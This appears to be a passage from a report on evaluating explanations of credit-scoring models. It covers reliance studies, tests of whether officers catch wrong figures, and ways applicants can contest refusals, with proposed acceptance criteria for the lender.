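| More than 80% find the wrong figure | 100 | At least 87 find it | 88%, if the true rate is 90% |
| More than 80% find the wrong figure | 200 | At least 170 find it | 99%, if the true rate is 90% |
| Fewer than 5% report an error in a correct letter | 100 | At most 1 reports one | 40%, if the true rate is 2% |
| Fewer than 5% report an error in a correct letter | 300 | At most 8 report one | 85%, if the true rate is 2% |

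The lender therefore needs more people with correct letters than with wrong ones. It should also decide beforehand how many tests to run, because a letter that works for exactly 80% of people has a 38% chance of reaching 87 successes at least once in ten tests.

### Who has to take the test

The calculation holds only for people like those in the sample. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Shymanski recruited online workers whose earlier clients had approved at least 97% of their work, and who are probably better than most people at following written instructions. The lender should ideally test a random sample of people it has recently refused, and count anyone who gives up as a failure. Liao and colleagues dropped five people who rushed through their survey, which makes sense for collecting considered opinions. The lender can't drop such people, because real applicants skim their letters too.

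Even when the sample is representative, the letter can pass overall while many people in one group don't understand it. Suppose 80 of the 100 participants grew up speaking the language of the letter and the other 20 learned it later. If 76 of the native speakers and 11 of the later learners find the error, the total is 87 and the letter passes, although 45% of the later learners missed the error.

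To prevent this, the lender should decide in advance which groups might struggle, such as older people or those who left school early, and recruit enough people from each to test every group against its own pass mark. A hundred people per group may not be enough, because with four groups, a letter that works for 90% of people in each would pass in all four only 59% of the time. With 200 people per group, it would pass in all four about 96% of the time.

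## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

A loan officer can understand the lender's formula and still make bad decisions with it. In the flat-price experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its price for an unusual flat. The lender wants the officer to follow the model's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting right advice underreliance.

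### Trust is a poor guide

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Twenty also asked people for ratings, such as how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported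 reliance therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and it doesn't indicate whether that advice was right.

Explanations can also inflate trust. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when truthful ones revealed the bias (cited in Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*).

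### Counting changed minds

To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide, see the advice, and decide again. They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = right advice accepted after a wrong first decision / all right advice received after a wrong first decision

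relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected after a right first decision / all wrong advice received after a right first decision

Neither ratio counts cases in which the person and the model agreed from the start.

Suppose a loan officer looks at 100 past loans and predicts which borrowers repaid. On his own he gets 70 right, while the model gets 80 right. They disagree about 40 of the loans, of which the model is right about 25 and the officer about 15. The lender tries out the model's advice with and without explanations:

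| Loans | Number | Officer is right in the end, without explanations | Officer is right in the end, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right from the start | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Officer wrong at first, advice right | 25 | 10 (relative AI reliance 40%) | 18 (relative AI reliance 72%) |
| Officer right at first, advice wrong | 15 | 12 (relative self-reliance 80%) | 6 (relative self-reliance 40%) |
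| Both wrong from the start | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 79 |

The explanations raise the officer's accuracy by two points, but he now abandons nine correct judgements to follow the model, up from three. A lender that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, and might not notice that the model alone gets 80 right. The more accurate the model is relative to the officer, the more loans fall into the second row of the table and the fewer into the third, so almost anything that makes him agree with it more often will improve the average.

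Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right about half of them. Some participants saw only the model's verdict, and others also saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. This is mildly encouraging, because people accepted more right advice without clearly accepting more wrong advice. But their final accuracy was only 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

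Other explanations may improve one ratio and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The confidence intervals are 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease, so it isn't clear which is larger.

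### Advice that turns out wrong by bad luck

Both ratios treat each piece of advice as either right or wrong, which suits loans poorly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) presents a hypothetical case in which a model gives the same advice on two identical applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and overridden it in the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer by whether he follows the model when he can expect it to do better than he would.

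*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. It separates the accuracy lost by following advice too often or too rarely from the accuracy lost by failing to tell good advice from bad. An officer who accepts 80% of recommendations may be accepting about the right number while still accepting some bad ones and rejecting some good ones.

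If a model correctly gives a group of borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, about three in ten will still default, so judging a loan officer by a handful of outcomes would mostly measure luck. Over enough loans, luck affects all officers about equally, and a lender can compare the default rates of officers who see the same applications with different explanations.

### Predicting a model and deciding with it

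Loan officers who can predict the model's output from an explanation might make better use of its advice. Buçinca and colleagues examined this assumption by showing people 24 plates of food. In one experiment, people saw how much fat was on each plate and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. In another, people saw the AI's answer and judged the plate themselves. The AI gave wrong answers for a quarter of the plates. It explained half of its answers by listing the ingredients it had recognised and the other half by showing four plates it considered similar.

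People who had to predict the AI's answers trusted and preferred explanations that showed photographs of similar plates. Those who had to judge the food themselves trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but they noticed the AI's errors better when they saw the photographs. For instance, if the AI has mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, photographs of fries make the mistake easy to see.

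Buçinca and colleagues think that asking people to predict a model's output makes them study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. A lender that picked an explanation because loan officers liked it or could use it to predict the model's output might therefore choose one that leads to worse decisions.

### Does the person add anything?

Explanations can raise people's accuracy merely by getting them to agree with a model more accurate than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that had seemed to favour explanations. In one, people judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 87% of the time.

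Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. People working with the model were more accurate than either alone. But adding explanations, even ones written by experts, did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the model's answer and confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

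One beer review opened with praise and ended with criticism. A reader who saw the praise highlighted as the reason for a "positive" verdict could easily stop reading there. The researchers tried to prevent this by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure, but this made no significant difference to accuracy either.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are similarly discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Another meta-analysis it cites found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that explanations did not increase the benefit.

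### Explanations that language models write

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which might help people more than highlights do. Mishra and colleagues tested this in a study published in November 2026. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right three-quarters of the time. Some people saw one overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Half of each group also got written explanations.

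| What people saw | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 |

The figures that the paper calls appropriate reliance are the percentages of decisions that were right. For both groups together, the explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. People therefore improved by agreeing more often with a model that was usually right, and there is no sign that they got better at spotting its errors. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group in the table.

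The separate verdicts also misled people. Participants followed the advice more often when the photographs and the technical details pointed to the same answer, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be just as accurate when the two disagreed.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. GPT-4o predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount or whether students would pass a course. The 320 participants saw its predictions alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these groups. Participants followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and across the explanation groups much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extreme persuasion seemed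 to put some people off, and they took longer to decide.

If a model is better than the people it advises, getting them to agree with it improves decisions on average. But a lender usually keeps loan officers in the process to catch its mistakes. An explanation that makes officers agree more often with the model, whether it is right or wrong, weakens that safeguard. It could also reduce their work to a "token review", which doesn't count as human involvement under European guidelines.

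### People may not engage with explanations

People may hardly read explanations and may take their presence as a sign that the model is competent. If so, a better explanation would change little, and the lender should get officers to think before they see the advice. Researchers have tried this by, for example, making people wait for the AI's explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which such measures led people to accept less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

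Inattention is probably not the whole problem. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and Marusich and colleagues revealed their explanations word by word to discourage skimming. The explanations still didn't help participants tell right advice from wrong, although neither method could make people think about what they read.

### Checking may cost too much effort

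Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching an error. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the answer. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, because checking the AI's route through a hard maze was much less work than finding one. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow or right answers paid more.

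Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this trade-off as a formula. Let P_AI be the probability that the model is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right after working on the case alone. A right decision earns the person γ, a wrong one costs β, and the work costs λ in effort. It pays to accept the advice whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

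Suppose a loan officer would be right 80% of the time and the model 75% of the time. If the reward for a right decision and the penalty for a wrong one (γ and β) are both 5, and the effort of working on the case himself (λ) is 1, he should accept the advice whenever the model has at least a 70% chance of being right. Accepting is worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 to him, while working on the case is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 2. He overrelies on the model because accepting its advice is worth more to him, even though he knows exactly how accurate it is.

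A bonus for independent work could change this calculation. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures, and each person could accept the AI's answer or solve the picture alone. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout:

| Pay for a right answer | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 pence, with no bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
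| 3 pence, plus 3 for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3 pence, plus 6 for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance. Some people gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve pictures themselves when they already agreed with the AI. The differences in accuracy were only about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, too small for an ordinary test to distinguish from chance, although the paper reports them as highly significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay affects how often people accept advice, but weak evidence that a bonus improves their decisions.

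### Explanations may give people nothing to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets someone verify the model's answer. If a model proposes a path through a maze, anyone can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can confirm that too. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film, since the rest of the review may be negative. By this account, an explanation that only describes how the model reached its answer doesn't help with an individual decision, even if the description is faithful.

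Researchers compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the model's answer, people and the model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the model's answer and confidence had been enough to produce the improvement without an explanation.

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies when the results were already available. One of the five, a study of a trivia quiz, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which people and the model together did not beat the model alone.

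The three accounts would lead a lender to write different requirements:

| Account | Prediction | What to require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People don't engage | Better explanations change little, but making people think first helps | The officer records his own decision before he sees the advice |
| Checking takes too much effort | Explanations help if they make checking much quicker than deciding alone, or if mistakes cost the officer more | An officer can check a recommendation within a set time during normal work |
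| There is nothing to check | More effort or pay won't help unless the explanation contains something the officer can verify | The explanation points to facts that he can compare with documents |

The accounts are compatible, and the maze studies support both of the last two, because a highlighted path is quick to check and also proves the answer. In lending, the most serious obstacle seems to be that no explanation can prove that someone will repay a loan. But an officer can check whether a debt ratio of 45% matches the bank statements, or whether an applicant's long record in a job still matters now that her factory is closing. A feature attribution could show the officer which figures are worth checking.

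### A requirement for loan officers

The lender could turn this into a requirement about wrong figures, which avoids the problem of luck because a figure either matches the documents or doesn't:

> L4. The explanation shall help loan officers override recommendations that rest on a wrong figure, without making them reject sound ones.
>
> *Acceptance criterion:* Officers decide on test applications from the documents, see the model's recommendation, and decide again. In some applications, testers have planted a wrong figure that reverses the recommendation. Officers who also see the explanation have a relative self-reliance at least 10 percentage points higher, and a relative AI reliance at most 5 points lower, than officers who see only the recommendation and the probability.

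Here, the right decision is the one the model would recommend with the correct figures. L4 therefore can't be used to test whether officers notice when the model itself is wrong, as with the closing factory. To test that, the lender could ask several experienced officers to agree on the right decision beforehand, much as Mishra and colleagues had three car experts judge the prices.

The comparison with officers who see the probability matters because Bansal and colleagues' explanations offered no significant advantage over showing the model's confidence. If the lender compared officers who see the explanation with officers who get no advice, it might credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the recommendation.

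The test also needs many decisions. In the example of 100 past loans, only 15 counted towards relative self-reliance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, the lender would need about 290 such cases in each group. At the same proportion, that means roughly 1,900 decisions per group. It would need more if each officer handled many applications, because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. Planting errors in half the applications would shorten the test, but officers who keep finding errors will become more suspicious than usual.

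### From crowd workers to professionals

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had lay participants and 7 used a simulated AI. Professionals know more about their work and have more to lose, so they may make different mistakes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, and both received advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. The tutors were right 71% of the time on average and the online workers 75%, partly because the tutors more often overrode correct advice. Adding written reasons to the advice made people follow wrong advice more often and didn't significantly improve accuracy. It also raised the tutors' average time per case from about 6 seconds to about 10.

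When the tutors saw only the AI's verdict, they gave the wrong answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The paper counts all of these errors as overreliance. But the tutors got 52% of such cases wrong without any AI, so the advice may have caused only a small part of the errors. The researchers didn't record a first decision before showing the advice, so they couldn't tell which errors the advice caused.

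Results in medicine are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Also showing them which parts of a scan had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice in that study was always correct, so it did not test whether explanations help people reject a wrong diagnosis.

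Together, these studies give a lender little reason to expect that explanations will help professionals where they didn't help lay people. But they suggest that the lender should watch for experienced staff relying too little on the model, as well as new staff relying on it too much.

The age of the models seems to matter less. Explanations made people agree more with a simple classifier in Bansal and colleagues' pilot study and with GPT-5.1 six years later, but didn't help them recognise wrong advice in either case. Models that have since overtaken GPT-5.1 may write explanations that are easier to check, but their advice is also harder to improve on. In Mishra and colleagues' study, people overrode about 28% of right advice and 39% of wrong advice, so roughly a third of their overrides corrected a mistake. If they overrode a model that was right 95% of the time at the same rates, only about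 7% of their overrides would correct a mistake. A lender with a very accurate model should therefore ask officers to override it when they find a wrong figure or know something the model doesn't, and not just because the explanation sounds unconvincing.

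## Whether an explanation lets people challenge a decision

Loan officers will miss some of the lender's mistakes, which leaves the refused applicant to catch them. If she thinks the refusal was a mistake, she can challenge it and ask the lender to reverse it, which is called contestation. This differs from recourse, in which she accepts the refusal as correct, changes her circumstances and applies again.

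Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose 2017 paper made counterfactual explanations popular, thought they would help with both recourse and contesting decisions. Huang and Grote quote their claim that counterfactuals provide "valuable information for data subjects to exercise their right to contest". But the two tasks call for different counterfactuals. A loan applicant seeking recourse needs to know about something she can change, such as her debts, whereas showing that a decision was discriminatory may require a counterfactual about a fixed trait, such as her age or ethnicity. Recourse also assumes that the lender was right and wants to help her. To contest a decision, she has to find the lender's error, which the lender may not want her to find.

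### Three decisions to compare

It helps to know what would make a refusal mistaken before asking which explanations are useful. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares the decision an organisation made with two decisions it should have made by its own standards. In the lender's case, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let x be her true figures and x̃ the figures on record. The true probability that someone with figures x repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂(x), and the threshold is τ. A decision of 1 means approval.

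| Decision | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct given the outcome | d* = y | Approve the people who would repay |
| Correct given the facts and the accepted risk | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve people whose true probability is above the threshold |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve people whose estimated probability, based on the recorded figures, is above the threshold |

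(The lender in the example also approves people exactly at the threshold, which makes no difference here.)

A lender that chooses a threshold accepts some mistakes. If the refused applicant's debt ratio really were 45% and the model were accurate, 45 of every 100 people like her would repay. Refusing all 100 would be correct given the facts and the accepted risk, even though it would turn out to be a mistake for those 45, whom nobody could identify in advance.

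Freiesleben and colleagues ask when a lender would have to reverse a decision to be consistent with its own principles. They focus on this because people settle most disputes by negotiating with the organisation, without going to court. They set aside objections such as an applicant's claim that a threshold of 0.5 is too strict or that lenders shouldn't consider years in the job.

### Four levels of error

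Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four things an applicant might be able to show, from the strongest grounds for a reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What she shows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong given the outcome | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the facts and the accepted risk | Her true figures put her above the threshold |
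| "Somewhere" contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar figures | It approves a similar applicant whom it should refuse |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar figures | It gives a similar applicant 0.30 when the true probability is 0.27, and correctly refuses her |

If her recorded figures are right, an error at the second level implies one at the third, which in turn implies one at the fourth. The top level doesn't fit into this chain, because a refusal that is wrong given the facts can, by luck, be right given the outcome. For example, the lender might refuse an applicant whose figures put her above the threshold, and she might then lose her job and be unable to repay any loan.

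### Why a strange explanation proves so little

Many researchers expect people to recognize bad decisions when the explanations clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues credit the most detailed version of this idea to Selbst and Barocas (2018), who argued that people need to combine explanations with their own intuitions. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a bigger loan improves an applicant's chances, she can object that this makes no sense.

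Freiesleben and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a large decision tree on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Someone who believes that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision can conclude that the tree got at least one of the two cases wrong. But the approval may be the mistake, in which case the lender should refuse both.

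An invented example shows that this can happen. Each applicant has a single input x between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. A faulty model estimates this probability as 2x for anyone below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused because the threshold is 0.5. She would learn from a counterfactual explanation that an x just above 0.25 would have been enough. She would be right to find this suspicious, but her refusal is correct. Among people with similar figures, the model's only wrong decisions are its approvals of those just above 0.25.

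A decision that reverses after a tiny change in the input may not reveal a fault in the model, because any threshold separates people who are almost the same. The loan formula has no fault, yet it would approve the refused applicant at a debt ratio of 42.5% and refuses her at 42.6%.

LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one case, supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same German applicant, it gave the amount requested a positive weight of 0.0614. If a bigger loan should never help, and LIME's approximation is close enough that the positive sign comes from the model, then the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar applicants. But these errors could leave every decision unchanged. For example, a model might raise an applicant's probability from 0.40 to 0.42 for a bigger loan when the true probability falls from 0.40 to 0.38, and she would be below the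 threshold either way.

Anchors, a third method, looks for conditions that are enough to determine the model's decision. A smaller decision tree refused everyone with a certain type of current-account record who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose an expert believes that people with good savings deserve such a loan. Ten past applicants in the data had good savings and also met the tree's conditions for refusal, so if the expert is right, the tree is wrong about them. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, shows only that there is an error somewhere near the decision being challenged.

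Their argument has a gap, because in the example they use as proof, the expert's rule doesn't cover the person whose decision is in question. If an applicant meets the conditions of a rule that entitles her to a loan without exception, the rule alone is enough to show that refusing her was wrong, and she doesn't need Anchors. Few such rules exist in lending, since large debts can outweigh good savings.

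Selbst and Barocas's idea still has some value. For a decision to count as contestable, Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A lender could reasonably ask staff to review an application when asking for more money would have improved its chances. It couldn't do this for every oddity, because most models make errors somewhere. The large German tree was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in about 70%.

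### Wrong data

An error in the input figures can justify reversing a decision. The clerk typed the refused applicant's debt ratio as 45%, which gave her a score of −0.2, below the threshold. Her true ratio of 40% would have given her a score of 0.2, and she would have got the loan.

A lender that trusts its model has to accept that the refusal was wrong, because it could defend the refusal only by questioning the model it uses for every other applicant.

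Whether the applicant discovers the mistake depends on what the letter contains. Suppose it gives a single counterfactual: "We would have approved your application if your income had been 44,000 euros." This is true of the model, and she knows that she earns 40,000, so nothing looks wrong. She might spend a year trying to earn another 4,000 euros, even though 36,000 would have been enough with her true debt ratio. A letter that lists the recorded values (40, 45% and 2 years) lets her see the error at once, if she knows or can work out her debt ratio.

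Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. They point out that a counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to concern that ratio. Such errors are more or less random, so no method for choosing counterfactuals can reliably pick the right one. Asking people to check their records is simpler.

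The error can also be in the figures the model receives. A perfect model given a wrong debt ratio still makes the right decision for those figures, so even a complete and faithful explanation of the model wouldn't reveal the problem. Requirement L1, which makes the lender list the figures the model used, therefore helps people challenge decisions more than a better explanation method would.

But finding a wrong figure isn't always enough to change the decision. If the applicant's true ratio were 43%, her score would be −0.04 and the lender would still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If only the debt ratio is wrong, she can already tell from the value that L3 puts in the letter whether correcting it would change the decision, but if several figures are wrong, she needs to test the corrections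 together.

### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as how the computer randomly divides the records between training and testing. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose another division of the lender's records had led to a weight of −0.075 for the debt ratio instead of −0.08, with the other weights unchanged. An applicant with a debt ratio of 45% would then have scored 0.025 and got the loan.

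Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the lender train many models by the same procedure, choosing them at random and without regard to the applicant, and tell her how far they disagree about her. Whichever decision is correct, the models that make the other one are wrong. If 60 of 100 models refuse her and 40 approve her, a model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

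chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This bound holds only if her recorded figures are right, and it doesn't give the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. The lender's chosen model might refuse two applicants, one whom 90 of the 100 models would approve and another whom only 10 would. The formula gives 10% for both, but the first applicant has a far better case. The lender should therefore report how many models would have approved the applicant, not just the smaller share.

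When retrained versions of a lender's model split closely on an applicant, the split shows that a refusal was partly a matter of chance, but not that approval would have been correct. Some approvals also depended on chance. The lender could sensibly have a person review close cases, or base every decision on the average of the models. Disagreement between models is probably least useful to applicants when the model is a simple formula fitted to plenty of data, because retraining it will change the decision only for people near the threshold.

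### Facts the model left out

The applicant may have a good argument based on something the loan model can't take into account, such as 30,000 euros in savings. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for a fact that would change the correct decision if it were added to the model's inputs. In their example, a student accused of cheating shows her professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The accusation may have been reasonable given her answers alone, but it no longer is after the professor has seen the drafts.

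They support this with a theorem that an organisation making the best possible use of additional information will, on average, make no more mistaken decisions than it did without it. But the theorem assumes that the organisation has this information about everyone. In practice, applicants will mention their savings and keep quiet about money they owe to relatives. A lender that accepted every favourable fact and never looked for unfavourable ones could make worse decisions.

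The lender also has no formula for savings. If it recorded past borrowers' savings, it could check whether, among those just above the threshold, borrowers with savings repaid more often. Otherwise, the applicant has to persuade a loan officer, so she has to give the explanation instead of the lender.

A counterfactual can help a person challenge a decision, though it can't make the challenge succeed on its own. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. From the counterfactual, he can work out which of the model's patterns doesn't fit him, and so which fact to bring up, though few patients would know enough to make the connection.

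### Discrimination and the choice of counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives the strongest grounds for a challenge when it concerns something the decision-maker wasn't allowed to consider. Huang and Grote think a rejected job applicant can demand a review solely because the employer's model would have selected him for an interview had he been white, with everything else the same. It doesn't matter whether another year of experience would also have got him the interview, or whether that counts as the smaller change.

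This is consistent with Freiesleben and colleagues, who consider only whether a decision is accurate by the organisation's own standards. An accurate model could still discriminate, so an applicant can have good grounds to object even when none of Freiesleben and colleagues' three kinds of evidence is available.

However, the applicant has to receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, a tester has to try every combination. For k characteristics that can each take two values, there are 2^k − 1 alternatives, which means 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out the damaging ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whom Huang and Grote cite, call this explanation hacking.

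Huang and Grote would let people ask the model their own what-if questions. A job applicant who suspects that he was denied an interview because of a personality test could then ask about the test, instead of only being told that a doctorate would have helped. The number of questions has to be limited, because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The limit would be very low for the loan model, which has only four numbers, because anyone who gets exact probabilities for four suitably chosen applicants can calculate all of them. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less per question.

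People may also waste their few questions if they don't know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who can't say which of his habits might be causing it until a doctor asks. They suggest that case workers help people choose their questions. This would cost more than sending an automatic letter, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. The lender can afford to list the recorded figures for every applicant, and it could reserve case workers for applicants who suspect something less obvious.

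### Would the lender follow its own principles?

The three kinds of evidence lead to a reversal only if the lender acts on them. Freiesleben and colleagues assume the lender's interests match those of an applicant who would repay, since the lender wants good borrowers, but they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Houston's school district said it couldn't correct a single teacher's score on its own, and the credit agency in the Austrian phone case gave its customer nothing more even after losing in court. These are only two cases, and both became known because they went so badly, but they show that an organisation can resist correcting its decisions even under legal pressure.

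A lender might neglect complaints even if it wants to lend to everyone above its threshold. Suppose it earns 1,000 euros from a loan that is repaid and loses 1,000 euros on a default, so it sets the threshold at its break-even point, a repayment probability of 0.5. Approving the applicant whose true probability is 0.55 would earn it 0.55 × 1,000 − 0.45 × 1,000 = 100 euros on average. If one complaint in five is justified, and each justified complaint would also earn it 100 euros, reviewing a complaint brings in an average of 20 euros. If the review costs 30 euros in staff time, the lender saves money by ignoring all complaints. The applicant may lose far more than 100 euros if she can't get the loan, but the lender doesn't bear that loss.

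So the lender's own principles aren't enough, and someone has to oblige it to respond. European consumer-credit law already lets applicants request a review. The lender could turn this into a requirement for wrong data:

> L5. When an applicant sends a document showing that the model used a wrong figure, the lender shall rerun the same version of the model on the corrected figures within five working days, and approve the application if the result reaches the threshold. To check this, testers submit 60 challenges to mock refusals, 30 of them with corrections large enough to change the decision. The lender meets the requirement if it approves those 30 and sends the other 30 applicants the new result in writing, all within the time limit.

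The requirement specifies the same version of the model because otherwise a lender could retrain its model in the meantime and refuse the applicant again for a new reason.

L5 helps only people who complain. Suppose 200 people lose a loan solely because of a wrong figure, 80% of them notice it, half of those write to the lender, and the lender reverses 90% of the decisions they challenge. Then 72 of the 200 get their loans. If the lender reversed every challenged decision, the number would rise only to 80. If instead everyone who noticed the error wrote in, it would rise to 144. Enclosing a short correction form with the letter might therefore achieve more than improving the review.

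### When fewer people appeal

An explanation can also persuade people not to challenge a decision. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show her there was no reason to appeal.

An experiment announced in November 2026 found that explanations discouraged appeals. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, one group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Everyone then rated their trust and intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

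| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

With an explanation, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected. They present the result as good for the legitimacy of courts.

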